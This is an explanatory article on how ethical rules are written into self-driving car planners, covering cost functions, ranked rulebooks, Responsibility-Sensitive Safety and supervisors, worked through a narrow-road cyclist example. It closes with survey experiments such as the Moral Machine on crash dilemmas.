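# Ethical rules in self-driving cars and whether they prevent anti-social driving without empathy

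## What an ethical rule layer is and what counts as anti-social driving

A self-driving car is a road vehicle whose software steers, accelerates and brakes with no human at the wheel. Some work as robotaxis, which carry paying passengers without a human driver on board. Waymo, which began in 2009 as Google's self-driving project, had driven more than 200 million miles this way by August 2026, according to its *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). Much of that driving involves small decisions about other people, such as how much room to leave a cyclist, when to let someone merge, and how long to wait behind a delivery van.

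Researchers have proposed writing ethics into the software for such moments, and for the much rarer cases when a crash is about to happen. An ethical rule layer is any explicit ethical logic that engineers add to the planner, the software that chooses the car's path and speed for the next few seconds. People disagree about whether such a layer can stop a car from driving in ways a bystander would call anti-social, and some neuroscientists argue that rules without feeling produce sociopathic machines.

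### From sensors to steering

Driving software repeats a loop many times a second, starting with perception. Waymo fits its cars with cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance by timing reflected laser pulses. The software compares the sensor data with a detailed map to locate the car, and identifies the cars, cyclists and pedestrians around it. The next step is prediction, in which the software computes several paths each of those road users might take. A cyclist's likely paths differ from a car's.

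Then the planner compares trajectories. A trajectory is one candidate path with its speeds, and a cost function is the formula that gives each trajectory a score, the lowest of which wins. Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Ethical Decision-Making in Automated Vehicles through Human Reasons-based Supervision*, used a planner that strings together short ready-made movements and keeps the cheapest chain. Its cost function has four terms:

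cost = w₁ × length + w₂ × smoothness + w₃ × obstacle clearance + w₄ × traffic rules

The terms penalize a path for being long, being jerky, running close to obstacles, or entering an area closed to traffic. The weights (w₁ to w₄) set how much each penalty counts. If the formula includes a cyclist at all, it is as an obstacle to avoid. In the last step, control, another program turns the chosen trajectory into a steering angle and an acceleration that the car can physically achieve.

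Not every car has such separate parts. Tesla, Wayve and Waabi build "end-to-end" neural networks that take in raw sensor data and put out steering commands, as Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026) reports. Tesla scrapped its older code for a design of this kind, and part of the company's explanation, which Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think* quotes, was that "codifying human values was really difficult." Waymo also relies on large trained models, so the gap is narrower than fans of either company tend to think. But its model additionally puts out an explicit list of objects and road features, and Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) explains that this gives a separate program something to check the trajectory against. (Waymo has a commercial interest here. As Axios points out, the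 standards it recommends suit a company with a long head start.)

A pure end-to-end network has no cost function on board that engineers could add a term to, so they have to apply an ethical rule through training or by checking the network's output.

### A cyclist on a narrow road

A useful situation for comparing designs is a car coming up behind a slow cyclist on a narrow two-way road. Crossing the solid centre line is prohibited, and cars are coming the other way.

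*Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons* (Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues, 2025) describes a similar problem, based on a real case. Tesla's Full Self-Driving Beta software stayed behind a cyclist on a no-passing road, while a human driver broke the rule and overtook. In the simulated version, the cyclist rides at 5 km/h, the speed limit is 30 km/h and each lane is 3.5 metres wide. The simulation leaves out oncoming traffic, which makes the problem much easier than the one above.

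The decision is hard when there is other traffic on the road. At the cyclist's pace, a kilometre takes twelve minutes instead of two. The German road code, the Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires a driver overtaking a cyclist to leave at least 1.5 metres in town and 2 metres outside it. Suppose the cyclist takes up the first 1.2 metres from the edge of the road and the car is 1.9 metres wide. With a 2-metre gap, the far side of the car is 5.1 metres across a 7-metre road, well over the centre line, which leaves exactly 1.9 metres for an oncoming car of the same width. So the car can follow the cyclist, pass too close, or wait for a break in the traffic and then cross the line illegally.

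### Four places for an ethical rule

Ethical logic can enter the planning step as a hard constraint, a priority order, a cost or a supervisor.

A hard constraint is a rule that no chosen trajectory may break. If the rule is "never pass a cyclist with less than 1.5 metres of clearance", the planner discards every trajectory that violates it before scoring the rest. Hard constraints are attractive because no amount of saved time can justify an exception. But a hard constraint such as "never cross a solid line" keeps the car behind the cyclist for as long as the line runs, even if the road is otherwise empty. And if every trajectory breaks some constraint, the planner has none left to choose from.

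Ranking the rules avoids an empty list of permitted options, because a lower rule counts only between options that do equally well on all higher ones. Charisi, Dennis and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Moral Autonomous Systems*, describe software that ranks principles such as "do no harm" and "do not damage property" and picks the action that violates the ranking least. Engineers call a ranked list of driving rules a rulebook, and they are still working on planners that can apply one fast enough for the road, for example in *Real-Time Rulebook-Aware Nonlinear MPC for Autonomous Driving with Priority-Biased Tiered Slacks* (2026). According to the review *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), ethics characteristically changes planning by turning rigid limits into ranked objectives, for example by placing the preservation of life above traffic rules. The car's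 choice then depends on the ranking. If avoiding injury comes first, staying behind the solid line second and saving time third, the car still never overtakes the cyclist, because following is just as safe and doesn't cross the line.

When an ethical rule is written as a cost, it becomes one more term in the planner's formula, and the planner trades it off against the others. The usual term is risk, the probability of a collision multiplied by the expected harm. In an invented example, passing the cyclist carries a 1 in 10,000 chance of a collision with a harm of 50 on some scale, so the risk is 0.005. Following the cyclist delays the passenger by 20 seconds. If the planner multiplies the cyclist's risk by a weight λ and counts each lost second as 1, passing adds 0.005λ to the total cost and following adds 20, so the car passes whenever λ is below 4,000. Here λ is an other-regarding weight,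 the number in an agent's objective that sets how much others' outcomes count relative to its own. Planners that distribute risk among road users use terms of this kind. According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026), most planning research has counted costs and benefits mainly from the car's own point of view. The paper defines driving ethics as considering them for everyone on the road.

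A supervisor sits outside the planner, checks its output and triggers replanning when a check fails. Suryana and colleagues built one for the cyclist problem. It scores the car's behaviour from 0 to 1 from the viewpoints of a policymaker, who wants the car to stay in its lane; a cyclist, who wants space and no car lingering close behind; and a driver, who wants to make progress. When any score drops below 0.7, the planner has to search again and can put a lower penalty on forbidden areas such as the oncoming lane. Without the supervisor, the simulated car followed the cyclist all the way and took 35 seconds to reach its goal. With it, the driver's score fell below the limit at 11.5 seconds, the car crossed into the other lane and back, and the trip took 18 seconds.

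An ethical supervisor therefore broke a traffic rule because the occupant was losing time. The cyclist also gained, since a car close behind is unpleasant, so the manoeuvre need not be selfish. But the scores do not guarantee considerate driving. In their other paper, Suryana and colleagues scored four trajectories for the same three parties. With equal weights, the overtake with the smallest gap scored best and patient following scored worst. More weight on the cyclist favoured a wide gap and more weight on the policymaker favoured staying behind, but the method does not settle which weights are right.

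Waymo's robotaxis have a supervisor, though the company presents it as a safety measure. The supervisor is a separate AI-based system that checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law, and Waymo calls it a "hard backstop."

### The trolley problem

A dilemma is a situation in which every available action harms someone. The standard example is the trolley problem. Philippa Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only choose which of two narrow tracks to take. Five workmen are on one track and one is on the other, and the tram will kill anyone on the track it enters.

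Foot thought it obvious that the driver should steer towards the single workman. She asked why the same arithmetic does not allow a judge to frame and execute an innocent man to stop a mob from killing five hostages. She answered that the driver has a duty not to injure either party and can only keep the injury as small as possible. The judge, she argued, would injure one person to aid others, and the duty to aid is generally weaker than the duty not to injure. Judith Jarvis Thomson later gave the problem its name. In the version most people know, which Charisi and colleagues retell, there is no driver, and "you" control a lever that can divert the trolley.

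Foot also remarked that in real life the man's death would hardly ever be certain. This uncertainty is normal on the road, where a planner works with probabilities of collision and seldom with known deaths. Suryana and colleagues add that trolley cases rarely come up in daily driving, which is why they study the cyclist instead.

### What makes driving anti-social

Anti-social driving puts risk, delay or fear on others for the driver's own gain, or disregards what others may fairly expect. An observer can look for signs of it, such as obstruction of other road users, without knowing anything about the software.

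Traffic law already covers much anti-social driving. The Crown Prosecution Service's *Road Traffic* guidance, which helps prosecutors in England and Wales choose charges, lists sudden lane changes, cutting into a line of vehicles and driving much too close to the vehicle in front as possible dangerous driving. Using a lane to jump a queue and "unnecessarily slow driving or braking without good cause" may be inconsiderate driving. The German code also forbids drivers to hold up traffic by going slowly without good reason. Its opening section requires road users not to harm or endanger anyone, and not to obstruct or bother anyone more than is unavoidable in the circumstances.

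An over-cautious car can therefore fail just by obstructing others, even if it never endangers anyone. Whether the car behind the cyclist is obstructing others is a matter of judgement. It has a strong reason to wait while traffic is coming the other way, but that reason seems weaker when the road ahead is clear and ten vehicles are stuck behind it. The German code requires the driver of a slower vehicle to slow down at a suitable place, or even stop, if that is the only way for several vehicles immediately behind to pass.

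Fair expectation is the hardest mark to define. Under Britain's *Road Traffic Act 1988*, a person drives carelessly when their driving falls below what would be expected of "a competent and careful driver", and inconsiderately only if it inconveniences other people. That standard concerns the driving and what the driver knew or should have known, not kindness or malice, so an observer could also judge a machine's driving by it.

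But *Being good (at driving)* (Fraade-Blanar, Favarò et al., 2025) separates expectations about what others will do, which come from experience, from expectations about what they ought to do. People expect many drivers to speed but don't think they should. A car that annoys the driver behind it by keeping to the limit has only failed to do what drivers usually do, and it has wronged no one. Local custom complicates this, since a lane change that counts as cutting someone off in one region may be ordinary and necessary in another.

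No agreed measure of good driving exists. Fraade-Blanar and colleagues reviewed the literature and found proposals based on smoothness, courtesy, assertiveness and predictability, among other things, and some of these conflict. Under an international standard, drivers should "show respect and kindness to other road users", which gives engineers little guidance. Counting events such as hard braking can mislead, because a driver who brakes hard may be avoiding a crash, and a penalty may discourage the right response. Formal models of a careful driver also differ. When other researchers compared two of them with recorded human driving, one generally reacted to hazards later than people did and the other earlier.

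The paper's proposal, "Drivership", measures driving by what society thinks drivers ought to do. It puts safety first, so unsafe driving can never qualify, however courteous it is, but discourteous driving can if it is safe. This order is defensible, though four of the seven main authors worked at Waymo, and it lets a car that needlessly holds up a street count as a good driver. Obstruction therefore deserves its own place in the definition.

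### Empathy, objectives and behaviour

People often use empathy to explain why a driver gave a cyclist plenty of room, but the word covers two abilities. Cognitive empathy means representing what another person perceives, wants or feels. A driver who sees a pothole ahead and notices the cyclist glance back uses it to work out that the cyclist is about to swing out. Affective empathy means being moved by another person's state, so that their distress feels bad to you too. When the cyclist wobbles, the driver feels alarmed and drops back.

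A driver can understand what other people feel without caring about them. For example, someone who tailgates a cyclist to frighten them off the road has a fair idea of what the cyclist feels and is using that knowledge.

Engineers already work on something like the cognitive kind of empathy. Researchers at the University of York compare anticipating how humans will react to an automated car with what psychologists call "theory of mind", the ability to estimate others' reactions by extrapolating from one's own mental states. Prediction software does a limited part of this when it computes where a cyclist may go next. Working out what the cyclist can see is a further step. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* gives the example of an automated car that overtakes a slower vehicle through its blind spot. A planner that calculates risk only from its own position may rate the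 pass as safe because it has the other vehicle in full view, even though the other driver doesn't know the car is there.

People arguing about ethical machines often confuse whether the car behaves well, whether it has the right objective, and whether it feels anything. The answers can differ, since a car whose objective gives other people no weight may still drive politely where collisions and fines are expensive, and a car with an admirable objective may hit a cyclist its sensors missed. We can judge behaviour from observation and crash records, but learning the objective requires examining the weights and the training. Neither kind of evidence settles whether the car feels anything. The supervisor described above computes the cyclist's "comfort" as a number from distance and time.

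Charisi and colleagues hold that the motive for a machine's ethical behaviour comes from its designers, its users and the regulators who keep order, rather than from the machine itself. They therefore want its behaviour to be verifiable, because each of those groups needs some assurance that the machine does what they wanted.

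## Formal designs: how ethical rules are written and what can be proved about them

Before anyone can verify that a car follows a wish such as "be considerate to cyclists", engineers have to turn the wish into something a computer can calculate. They can choose from several mathematical forms. Given the same three concerns about a cyclist, a planner may squeeze past, cross a solid line or wait indefinitely, depending on which form the engineers chose.

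### The cyclist in numbers

In this version of the earlier example, the car is behthe cyclist on the narrow road, but nothing is coming the other way. The car can keep following, pass inside its own lane with a gap of only 0.4 metres, or cross the solid line and leave plenty of room. The penalties in this example are invented.

| Option | Gap too small | Delay | Line crossed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
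| Keep following | 0 | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Pass inside the lane | 6 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Cross the line with a wide gap | 0 | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A planner that adds up the penalties picks the close pass, because its total of 6 is the lowest. An engineer who dislikes this can double the weight on the gap. The close pass then totals 12, so the car crosses the line instead.

But suppose oncoming traffic rules out crossing, and the delay penalty grows as the car waits. Once the penalty exceeds 12, the car squeezes past the cyclist. A heavier finite weight on the gap only postpones this: as long as the delay penalty can keep growing, a long enough wait will lead the car to put the cyclist at risk for its passenger's convenience.

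Hard constraints on the gap and the line remove the price, but they leave only endless following.

If the rules are ranked gap first, then delay, then line, the car rejects the close pass because it is the only option that violates the gap rule. Following and crossing the line do equally well on the gap rule, so the car crosses because that causes less delay. If the line rule ranks above the delay rule, the car follows instead. The choice depends only on which option does worse on each rule, so the sizes of the penalties don't matter. If oncoming traffic makes crossing impossible, the car follows under either ranking, however long the delay.

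### Duties as constraints, consequences as costs

In *Implementable Ethics for Autonomous Vehicles*, Gerdes and Thornton (2016) matched cost functions and hard constraints to two schools of moral philosophy. A cost function scores a trajectory much as consequentialism judges an act by its results. A hard constraint works like the duties in deontology that apply whatever the results.

They start from an ordinary steering controller, which minimizes

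J = C₁ Σ e(i)² + C₂ Σ |δ(j+1) − δ(j)|

Here e(i) is the car's predicted distance from its desired path at each of several future moments, and δ is the steering angle. The first term penalizes straying from the path and the second penalizes abrupt steering. An engineer could add a term for hitting a pedestrian and weight it a million times more heavily than the others. But weights of such different sizes can make the calculation produce rapidly changing or extreme commands, and they obscure the fact that avoiding a pedestrian simply ranks above the other goals. Gerdes and Thornton therefore make collision avoidance a constraint.

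They also have ethical doubts about pure cost functions. In an example they take from the engineer Noah Goodall, a car that must hit one of two motorcyclists hits the one wearing a helmet, because that rider is more likely to survive. Each such choice reduces expected harm, but a policy of doing so would punish people for wearing helmets.

When a dilemma leaves the planner no permitted option, designers usually add a slack variable, which lets the planner break a constraint for a very high penalty. Gerdes and Thornton set the penalties so that the car gives first priority to avoiding pedestrians and cyclists, then other vehicles, then other objects. Their car follows its duties until they conflict and then compares penalties, which is also how it would handle a trolley problem.

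The rules refer to collisions rather than harm because a car can't estimate injuries well from laser measurements, which may not reveal a person's posture, but can usually tell a pedestrian from a van. This wording also means the car has no duty to sacrifice itself in an accident that would otherwise not have involved it. Foot's view that the duty not to injure is stronger than the duty to aid supports this. The rules may occasionally produce a bad result, such as heavy damage to property to spare a pedestrian a bruise, but Gerdes and Thornton think society might accept that for the sake of clarity.

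Gerdes and Thornton treat traffic law differently, because human drivers do. People roll through stop signs and cross double yellow lines to get around parked vans, so they seem to treat breaking the law as a penalty to weigh against other goals. In a simulation of a car whose lane is blocked, hard constraints on the lane boundaries made the car brake to a stop, creating a larger obstacle for everyone behind. With soft constraints, which penalize crossing the boundary but allow it, the car went around. Gerdes and Thornton would still penalize crossing heavily wherever the car cannot see far enough ahead.

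The approach has run on a real vehicle. Thornton (2018), in *Autonomous vehicle motion planning with ethical considerations*, tested versions of the steering controller on an obstructed two-lane road with a double yellow line, and a separate speed controller for pedestrian crossings on a closed course. These tests show that the calculations are fast enough to steer a car, but they provide little evidence of how people in ordinary traffic would experience it.

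### Ranking the people at risk

An engineer can rank road users instead of rules. Wang and colleagues (2020) did this with model predictive control, in which the software plans a few seconds ahead, carries out the first step and then plans again with fresh data. According to *Learning to Drive Ethically* (2025), their planner reduces collision risk for road users in descending order of priority. Under this method, called lexicographic, the planner considers the risk to a lower-ranked person only when choosing between trajectories that are equally safe for everyone ranked higher.

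Such an order can give strange results when applied strictly. Suppose one trajectory carries a risk of 0.0010 for a pedestrian and 0.05 for the car's passenger, and another carries risks of 0.0011 and 0.001 respectively. The planner chooses the first, which makes the passenger's risk 50 times higher to reduce the pedestrian's by about a tenth.

Risks are continuous and almost never tie exactly, so a planner that uses lower-ranked people's risks only to break ties may give those risks almost no weight. Engineers can let the planner treat nearly equal risks as equal, but choosing the threshold again means trading one person's risk against another's. *Learning to Drive Ethically* says that control methods of this kind offer verifiable safety guarantees but often need careful tuning and depend on policies fixed in advance. The ranking is also contentious, and some official codes restrict the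 distinctions a car may draw between people. Other planners avoid a ranking and distribute risk using weighted costs.

### Rulebooks

Thresholds make ties between trajectories common. If a rule requires 1.5 metres of clearance, every trajectory that meets it scores zero, and lower-ranked rules can decide among them. In *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks*, Censi, Slutsky and colleagues (2019) built a system on rules like this for the cars of nuTonomy, a self-driving company.

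Each rule is a function that takes a complete outcome, including everyone's movements, and returns a number. Zero means full compliance and a larger number means a worse violation. A speed-limit rule might return the time spent above 45 km/h, so that a car with a good reason to speed does so only briefly. A rule about hitting people could return the kinetic energy transferred to their bodies, so that braking still lowers the number when a crash can't be avoided.

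A rulebook is a set of rules with a priority order, which may be partial. In *Rule-based Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021), one rule can rank above another, two rules can rank equally, or their relative rank can be left unspecified. Under this order, outcome x is at least as good as outcome y if, for every rule that x violates more than y does, x violates some higher-ranked rule less than y does.

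Censi and colleagues tried two orders on the planner of their test car, a Renault Zoe, as it approached a stationary vehicle. Both put "do not get stuck" above everything else except where noted, with path length last:

- With clearance second and lane-keeping third, the planned path crossed the lane boundary and left enough room.
- With lane-keeping second and clearance third, the path stayed in the lane and passed too close.

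A priority order therefore does not by itself protect other road users. If the stationary vehicle had been a slow cyclist, the lane-keeping order would have produced the same close pass as the weighted sum. A priority order prevents this only if clearance ranks above both staying in the lane and the car's progress.

Another of their experiments resembles a trolley problem. The planner received false data in which two vehicles suddenly appeared about 12 metres ahead, one in each lane, moving slowly towards the car. The car was travelling at 9.5 metres per second and could brake at no more than 3.5 m/s², so it could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, it swerved into the opposite lane, because the longer path gave it more distance to slow down. When avoiding collisions that were its own fault took priority over avoiding those caused by others, it stayed in its lane and hit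 the vehicle that was driving the wrong way, at a higher speed than if it had swerved. That priority may suit a company worried about legal liability, but a bystander could reasonably ask why avoiding blame should matter more than reducing injury.

Censi and colleagues proved that three kinds of change to a rulebook preserve every strict preference already in it: settling a priority that was left open, merging equally ranked rules in a suitable way, and adding a new rule below all the others. A government could therefore publish a short list of ranked safety rules, and manufacturers could extend it in these ways without reversing any of its strict preferences.

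The company's production code had about 15 rules. Censi and colleagues estimated that fully covering Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including rare ones such as not scaring farm animals.

Researchers also use rulebooks to test planners. *ScenicRules* (Chang, Beyazit and colleagues, 2026) formalizes 19 driving objectives, from avoiding collisions with vulnerable road users to keeping to the centre of the lane. To score a drive, it gives each rule a weight of 2 to the power of the number of rules ranked below it. In a fully ranked list of four rules, the weights are 8, 4, 2 and 1, so breaking the top rule counts for more than breaking all the others together. A sum of these weights can reproduce the priority order, but only if each rule is counted as either broken or kept.

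Chang and colleagues compared their rules and rankings with a public dataset of people's preferences between trajectories and found that they matched well. They also found that small choices of wording matter. The planner avoids a single very close approach if a clearance rule counts only the worst moment, but avoids staying slightly too near for a long time if the rule adds up all the violations. A cyclist might object to either behavior, and it is unclear from the instruction "keep your distance" which is worse.

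### Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known attempt to prove that a car drives safely comes from Mobileye, which makes driver-assistance and self-driving technology. In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) wanted an alternative to demonstrating safety by counting miles driven. They estimated that it would take about 30 billion miles of driving to show statistically that a car's fatality rate was one in a billion hours. That is 150 times what Waymo had driven by August 2026, and the driving would have to be repeated after a change to the planning software.

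The Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) model turns the legal duty of care into five rules. Drivers must not hit anyone from behind, cut in recklessly, or take the right of way by force. They must be careful where visibility is limited, and must avoid an accident if they can do so without causing another. The last rule doesn't resolve the trolley problem, in which avoiding one accident always causes another.

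The rule about hitting someone from behind has an exact formula. The smallest safe distance between a rear car and the car in front is

d = v_r ρ + ½ a ρ² + (v_r + ρa)² / 2b_min − v_f² / 2b_max

or zero if the result is negative. The speeds of the rear and front cars are v_r and v_f. The formula assumes the worst. The front car suddenly brakes at b_max, the hardest braking considered reasonable. The rear car takes ρ seconds to respond and may accelerate at up to a in the meantime. It then brakes at b_min or harder. The first three terms add up the distance the rear car needs to stop, and the last subtracts the front car's stopping distance.

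For example, if both cars travel at 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 4 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the safe distance is about 23 metres.

The proof uses induction, showing that safety at one stage carries over to the next. A car starts at a safe distance. If the distance later becomes unsafe, the car must brake as the formula assumes. By the definition of a safe distance, it then can't hit the car in front before it stops or the gap is safe again. If it stops first, it stays put until the gap is safe. Either way, the car is back at a safe distance, and the argument repeats. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023), a formal verification of RSS, has separate theorems for cars travelling in the same direction and for cars meeting head-on.

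The proof fails if the front car brakes harder than b_max. Raising b_max makes this less likely but requires a longer gap. If the front car could stop instantly, the safe distance in the example would grow to about 35 metres, and Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues warn that traffic could not flow normally under that assumption. They want regulators to settle these numbers, so the proof still depends on someone's judgement about how much caution other people should put up with.

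RSS also leaves out a kind of cooperation that drivers might expect of each other. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered requiring the front car to speed up a little when another car approaches fast from behind. But that duty could conflict with the duty to brake for a car ahead, and the planner would have to consider all the vehicles together. They instead chose definitions that keep the calculation simple by letting the planner work out a limit for each neighbour separately and obey the strictest.

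The cyclist example shows that a car can keep a safe distance and still be discourteous. With the same illustrative values and both parties moving at 5 km/h, the formula gives a safe following distance of about 1.5 metres. A car could follow the cyclist at that distance for a kilometre and still obey the rule. Suryana and colleagues put the distance at which a car feels too close at 8 metres, based on studies of cyclists.

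### Supervision by human reasons

The supervisor turns feelings like this into formulas. The driver's score stays at 1 until the car has spent 10 seconds within 12 metres of the cyclist. It then decays exponentially and drops below the limit of 0.7 in a little under 2 seconds, which is why the supervisor overtook the cyclist in simulation. The cyclist's score falls when the car is closer than 8 metres, and falls further if the car stays that close for more than 5 seconds.

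The policymaker's score is e^(−0.2d), where d is how many metres the car has strayed over the centre line. In the middle of an oncoming lane 3.5 metres wide, d is 1.75 and the score is still just above 0.70. A car could therefore drive down the wrong side of the road without the policymaker's score triggering a new plan. The constants are adjustable, and Suryana and colleagues present them as a starting point, but the example shows how easily a design can include a party's score while giving that party almost no influence.

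The supervisor offers less certainty than RSS. The planning problem as written requires every score to stay above its limit, but in the simulation a low score only triggers a search for another trajectory, which isn't guaranteed to satisfy everybody. The cyclist's and policymaker's scores both dropped for a while during the overtake. Suryana and colleagues leave the choice between conflicting reasons to future work, and they acknowledge that a fixed limit can't capture how a driver judges oncoming traffic or a hill that blocks the view.

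Suryana and colleagues tried to prevent neglect in their companion method by multiplying the total score by a "balance" factor that drops to zero when any party's weight is zero. But once the weights are fixed, the factor is the same for every trajectory, so it cannot change which one is chosen. It can only discourage engineers from choosing lopsided weights. Both methods have so far been tested only with one car and one cyclist on a simulated road.

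### Rules in learned driving models

All these designs assume a planner that compares trajectories using written criteria, but many newer systems learn to drive from examples instead. *TrafficSignBench* (2026) points out that the training objective for such planners doesn't explicitly include traffic regulations, so engineers often filter out illegal trajectories afterwards. *Old-School Planners Drive (Sometimes) Better Than Learned Ones* (2026) lists shortcuts that learned planners pick up, such as copying the expert's previous action. It also names two systems, SafetyNet and InterFuser, that use handwritten rules to check or constrain a learned planner.

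Developers can also introduce rules during training. In *Competent Autonomous Driving Through Fine-Tuning Vision–Language–Action Models with Symbolic Traffic Rules*, Dagda, Asodia and colleagues (2026) first trained a model that turns camera images and text into throttle and steering commands, using expert driving as the example to imitate. They then had it propose several actions for each scene. A separate program projected each action a short way into the future and checked it against parts of Britain's Highway Code on speed, following distance and priority for pedestrians and cyclists. An action scored +1 for each applicable rule it satisfied and −1 for each it broke, and it lost points for departing from the expert's action.

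The best version raised the share of rule checks passed from 92.9% to 97.6%, which cut failures by about two-thirds. The researchers saw no violations of the priority rule in the samples they evaluated. This is a good result for such a simple reward, but the test used recorded data from a simulator, so the model's driving never affected the situations it faced next.

The reward also averages the rules' scores without ranking the rules, so failing to yield to a pedestrian while obeying the speed and distance rules gets the same reward as yielding but driving slightly too fast. Another image model determines which rules apply. If it fails to detect a pedestrian, the priority rule stays inactive and driving on does not reduce the reward.

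*Learning to Explain While Planning* (2026) uses graded penalties that are close to zero while a rule holds and rise smoothly with the severity of a violation. It rescales the penalties to comparable sizes before combining them in the training objective. This keeps one rule from dominating the others, but the balance between ethical rules again depends on weights. Strict rankings are still used mostly in conventional planners, such as the one in *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (2026). Learned models can at least be tested against ranked rules, since the benchmark of Chang and colleagues also accepts end-to-end systems.

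### What a proof covers

A proof about one of these planners shows that the chosen plan obeys the written rules, provided that the car perceives its surroundings correctly and other road users stay within the assumed limits. Such a proof is useful because it covers more combinations of speeds and distances than any test programme could try, and an engineer can check it before the car goes on the road.

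The condition about perception is hard to meet, because a planner can keep the correct distance from a cyclist only if the software locates the cyclist accurately. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues treat sensing errors separately, with statistical tests and redundant sensors, because no argument about braking distances can rule them out. Robotaxis have broken even the simple rule of stopping for a school bus, which depends on the system recognizing the bus and applying the rule.

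Courtesy is harder to define, but engineers can write some of it into rules that can be checked. One rule in *ScenicRules* requires a car to slow down sufficiently when it is about to come near a vulnerable road user, which is roughly what a considerate driver does to show a pedestrian that they have been seen. But Charisi and colleagues argue that programmers can implement a general ethical guideline only by reducing it to one interpretation, preferably a clear one. Suryana and colleagues, for example, reduce a cyclist's comfort to two numbers, 8 metres and 5 seconds. A nervous child on a bicycle may need more, so a correct proof that the car respected both numbers would not show that the child was comfortable.

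A proof also can't establish which rules to adopt. The theorems about rulebooks hold whether the cyclist's clearance is ranked first or last. Censi and colleagues consider it settled that human safety comes first, but they regard nearly every other priority as open to discussion. They want national or global regulations to set the important ones after a public debate, so that engineers don't have to.

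## Dilemma experiments on people and on trained models

Censi and colleagues want a public debate about which rules should come first, and more than ten years of experiments can inform it. Psychologists have asked millions of people whom a self-driving car should hit when it has to hit someone, and engineers have begun to ask trained models similar questions. The answers help to show which rules people would accept, but they are less useful for understanding everyday driving because nearly all of the experiments concern unavoidable crashes.

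### What people approve of and what they would buy

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, surveyed US residents through Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small jobs for pay. In the first of six surveys, 182 people considered a car that could either kill ten pedestrians or sacrifice its one passenger, and 76% thought sacrificing the passenger was more moral. In a second survey of 451 people, only 23% approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of pedestrians saved.

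People were much less keen to own such a car. In the third survey, participants who imagined riding with a family member still rated the sacrifice as moral on average. But their median likelihood of buying a car that would sacrifice them and their relative was 19 out of 100, compared with 50 for a car that would protect them even if that meant killing 10 or 20 pedestrians. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among several algorithms. The one that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 for use in other people's cars, but only 33 for a car they would buy themselves.

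Bonnefon and colleagues call this a social dilemma. Everyone might be safer if all cars minimized casualties, but each buyer is tempted to choose a car that puts its own passengers first. That choice comes close to the definition of anti-social driving, since the buyer gains safety by putting risk on strangers.

A law requiring self-driving cars to minimize casualties could remove the temptation, but it might also discourage people from buying them. In the sixth survey, the median likelihood of buying a self-driving car was 59 without such a law and 21 with it. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore worry that the law could lead to more deaths overall if it delays a technology that prevents many ordinary crashes.

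*Autonomous Driving Ethics* (Geisslinger, Poszler and colleagues, 2021) describes a proposal to let passengers set an "ethical knob" anywhere between altruist and egoist, with a higher insurance premium for the selfish end. The premium might cover the cost of extra accidents, but pedestrians would never have agreed to the arrangement. A competing proposal, based on game theory, is to make one setting mandatory for everyone, on the grounds that this would serve society better.

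The purchase figures are weak evidence about today's market. They record what people said in 2015, when hardly anyone had ridden in a self-driving car, and Bonnefon and colleagues warned that attitudes might change. The surveys also assume that the person at risk chooses the car. Robotaxi passengers can refuse to get in, but they don't choose the planner's priorities.

Other experiments have also found a gap between principle and self-interest. Mayer, Bell and Buchner (2021), in *Self-protective and self-sacrificing preferences of pedestrians and passengers in moral dilemmas*, asked people to judge dilemmas as a passenger, a pedestrian or an observer. The action people preferred depended strongly on their role, and they tended to protect themselves even when there were clearly more people on the other side. They were more inclined to minimize deaths when more lives were at stake. A further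 experiment found no sign that a wish to look good had distorted the answers.

### The Moral Machine

Bonnefon and colleagues tested only a few considerations at a time, and only on Americans. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2018), in *The Moral Machine experiment*, wanted to compare many considerations at once and across the world, which takes far more answers than an ordinary survey can collect. So they built a game-like website, the Moral Machine, which went online in June 2016 and gathered 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

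A user sees two pictures of the same unavoidable crash and clicks on the outcome they prefer. The car stays on course in one and swerves in the other, and each outcome kills a different group of one to five characters. In one example, staying on course kills two elderly men and an elderly woman who are crossing against the signal, while swerving kills a man, a woman and a boy inside the car.

The scenarios vary the characters' species, number, age, sex, fitness and social status. They also vary whether the characters are passengers or pedestrians, whether the pedestrians are crossing legally, and which group dies if the car does nothing. A single choice isn't enough to tell which of these features mattered to the user, so Awad and colleagues used conjoint analysis. This method estimates from millions of choices how much each feature changes a group's probability of survival, averaged over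 the other features. For age, the difference in survival probability between young and old was 0.49. One of the two groups always survives, so this means users spared the younger group about three times in four.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over animals, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users also tended to spare people who were crossing legally, women, fit people and those of higher status. They only slightly preferred sparing pedestrians over passengers, and staying on course over swerving.

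Almost half a million users also answered questions about themselves. Their sex, age, income, education, politics and religion changed the strength of some preferences but did not reverse any. Differences between countries were larger. Awad and colleagues sorted 130 countries into three clusters. The preference for the young was weaker in a mainly Asian and Middle Eastern cluster that includes Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia. It was stronger in a cluster of Latin America, France and some territories with French ties, where people also favoured women and fit characters more.

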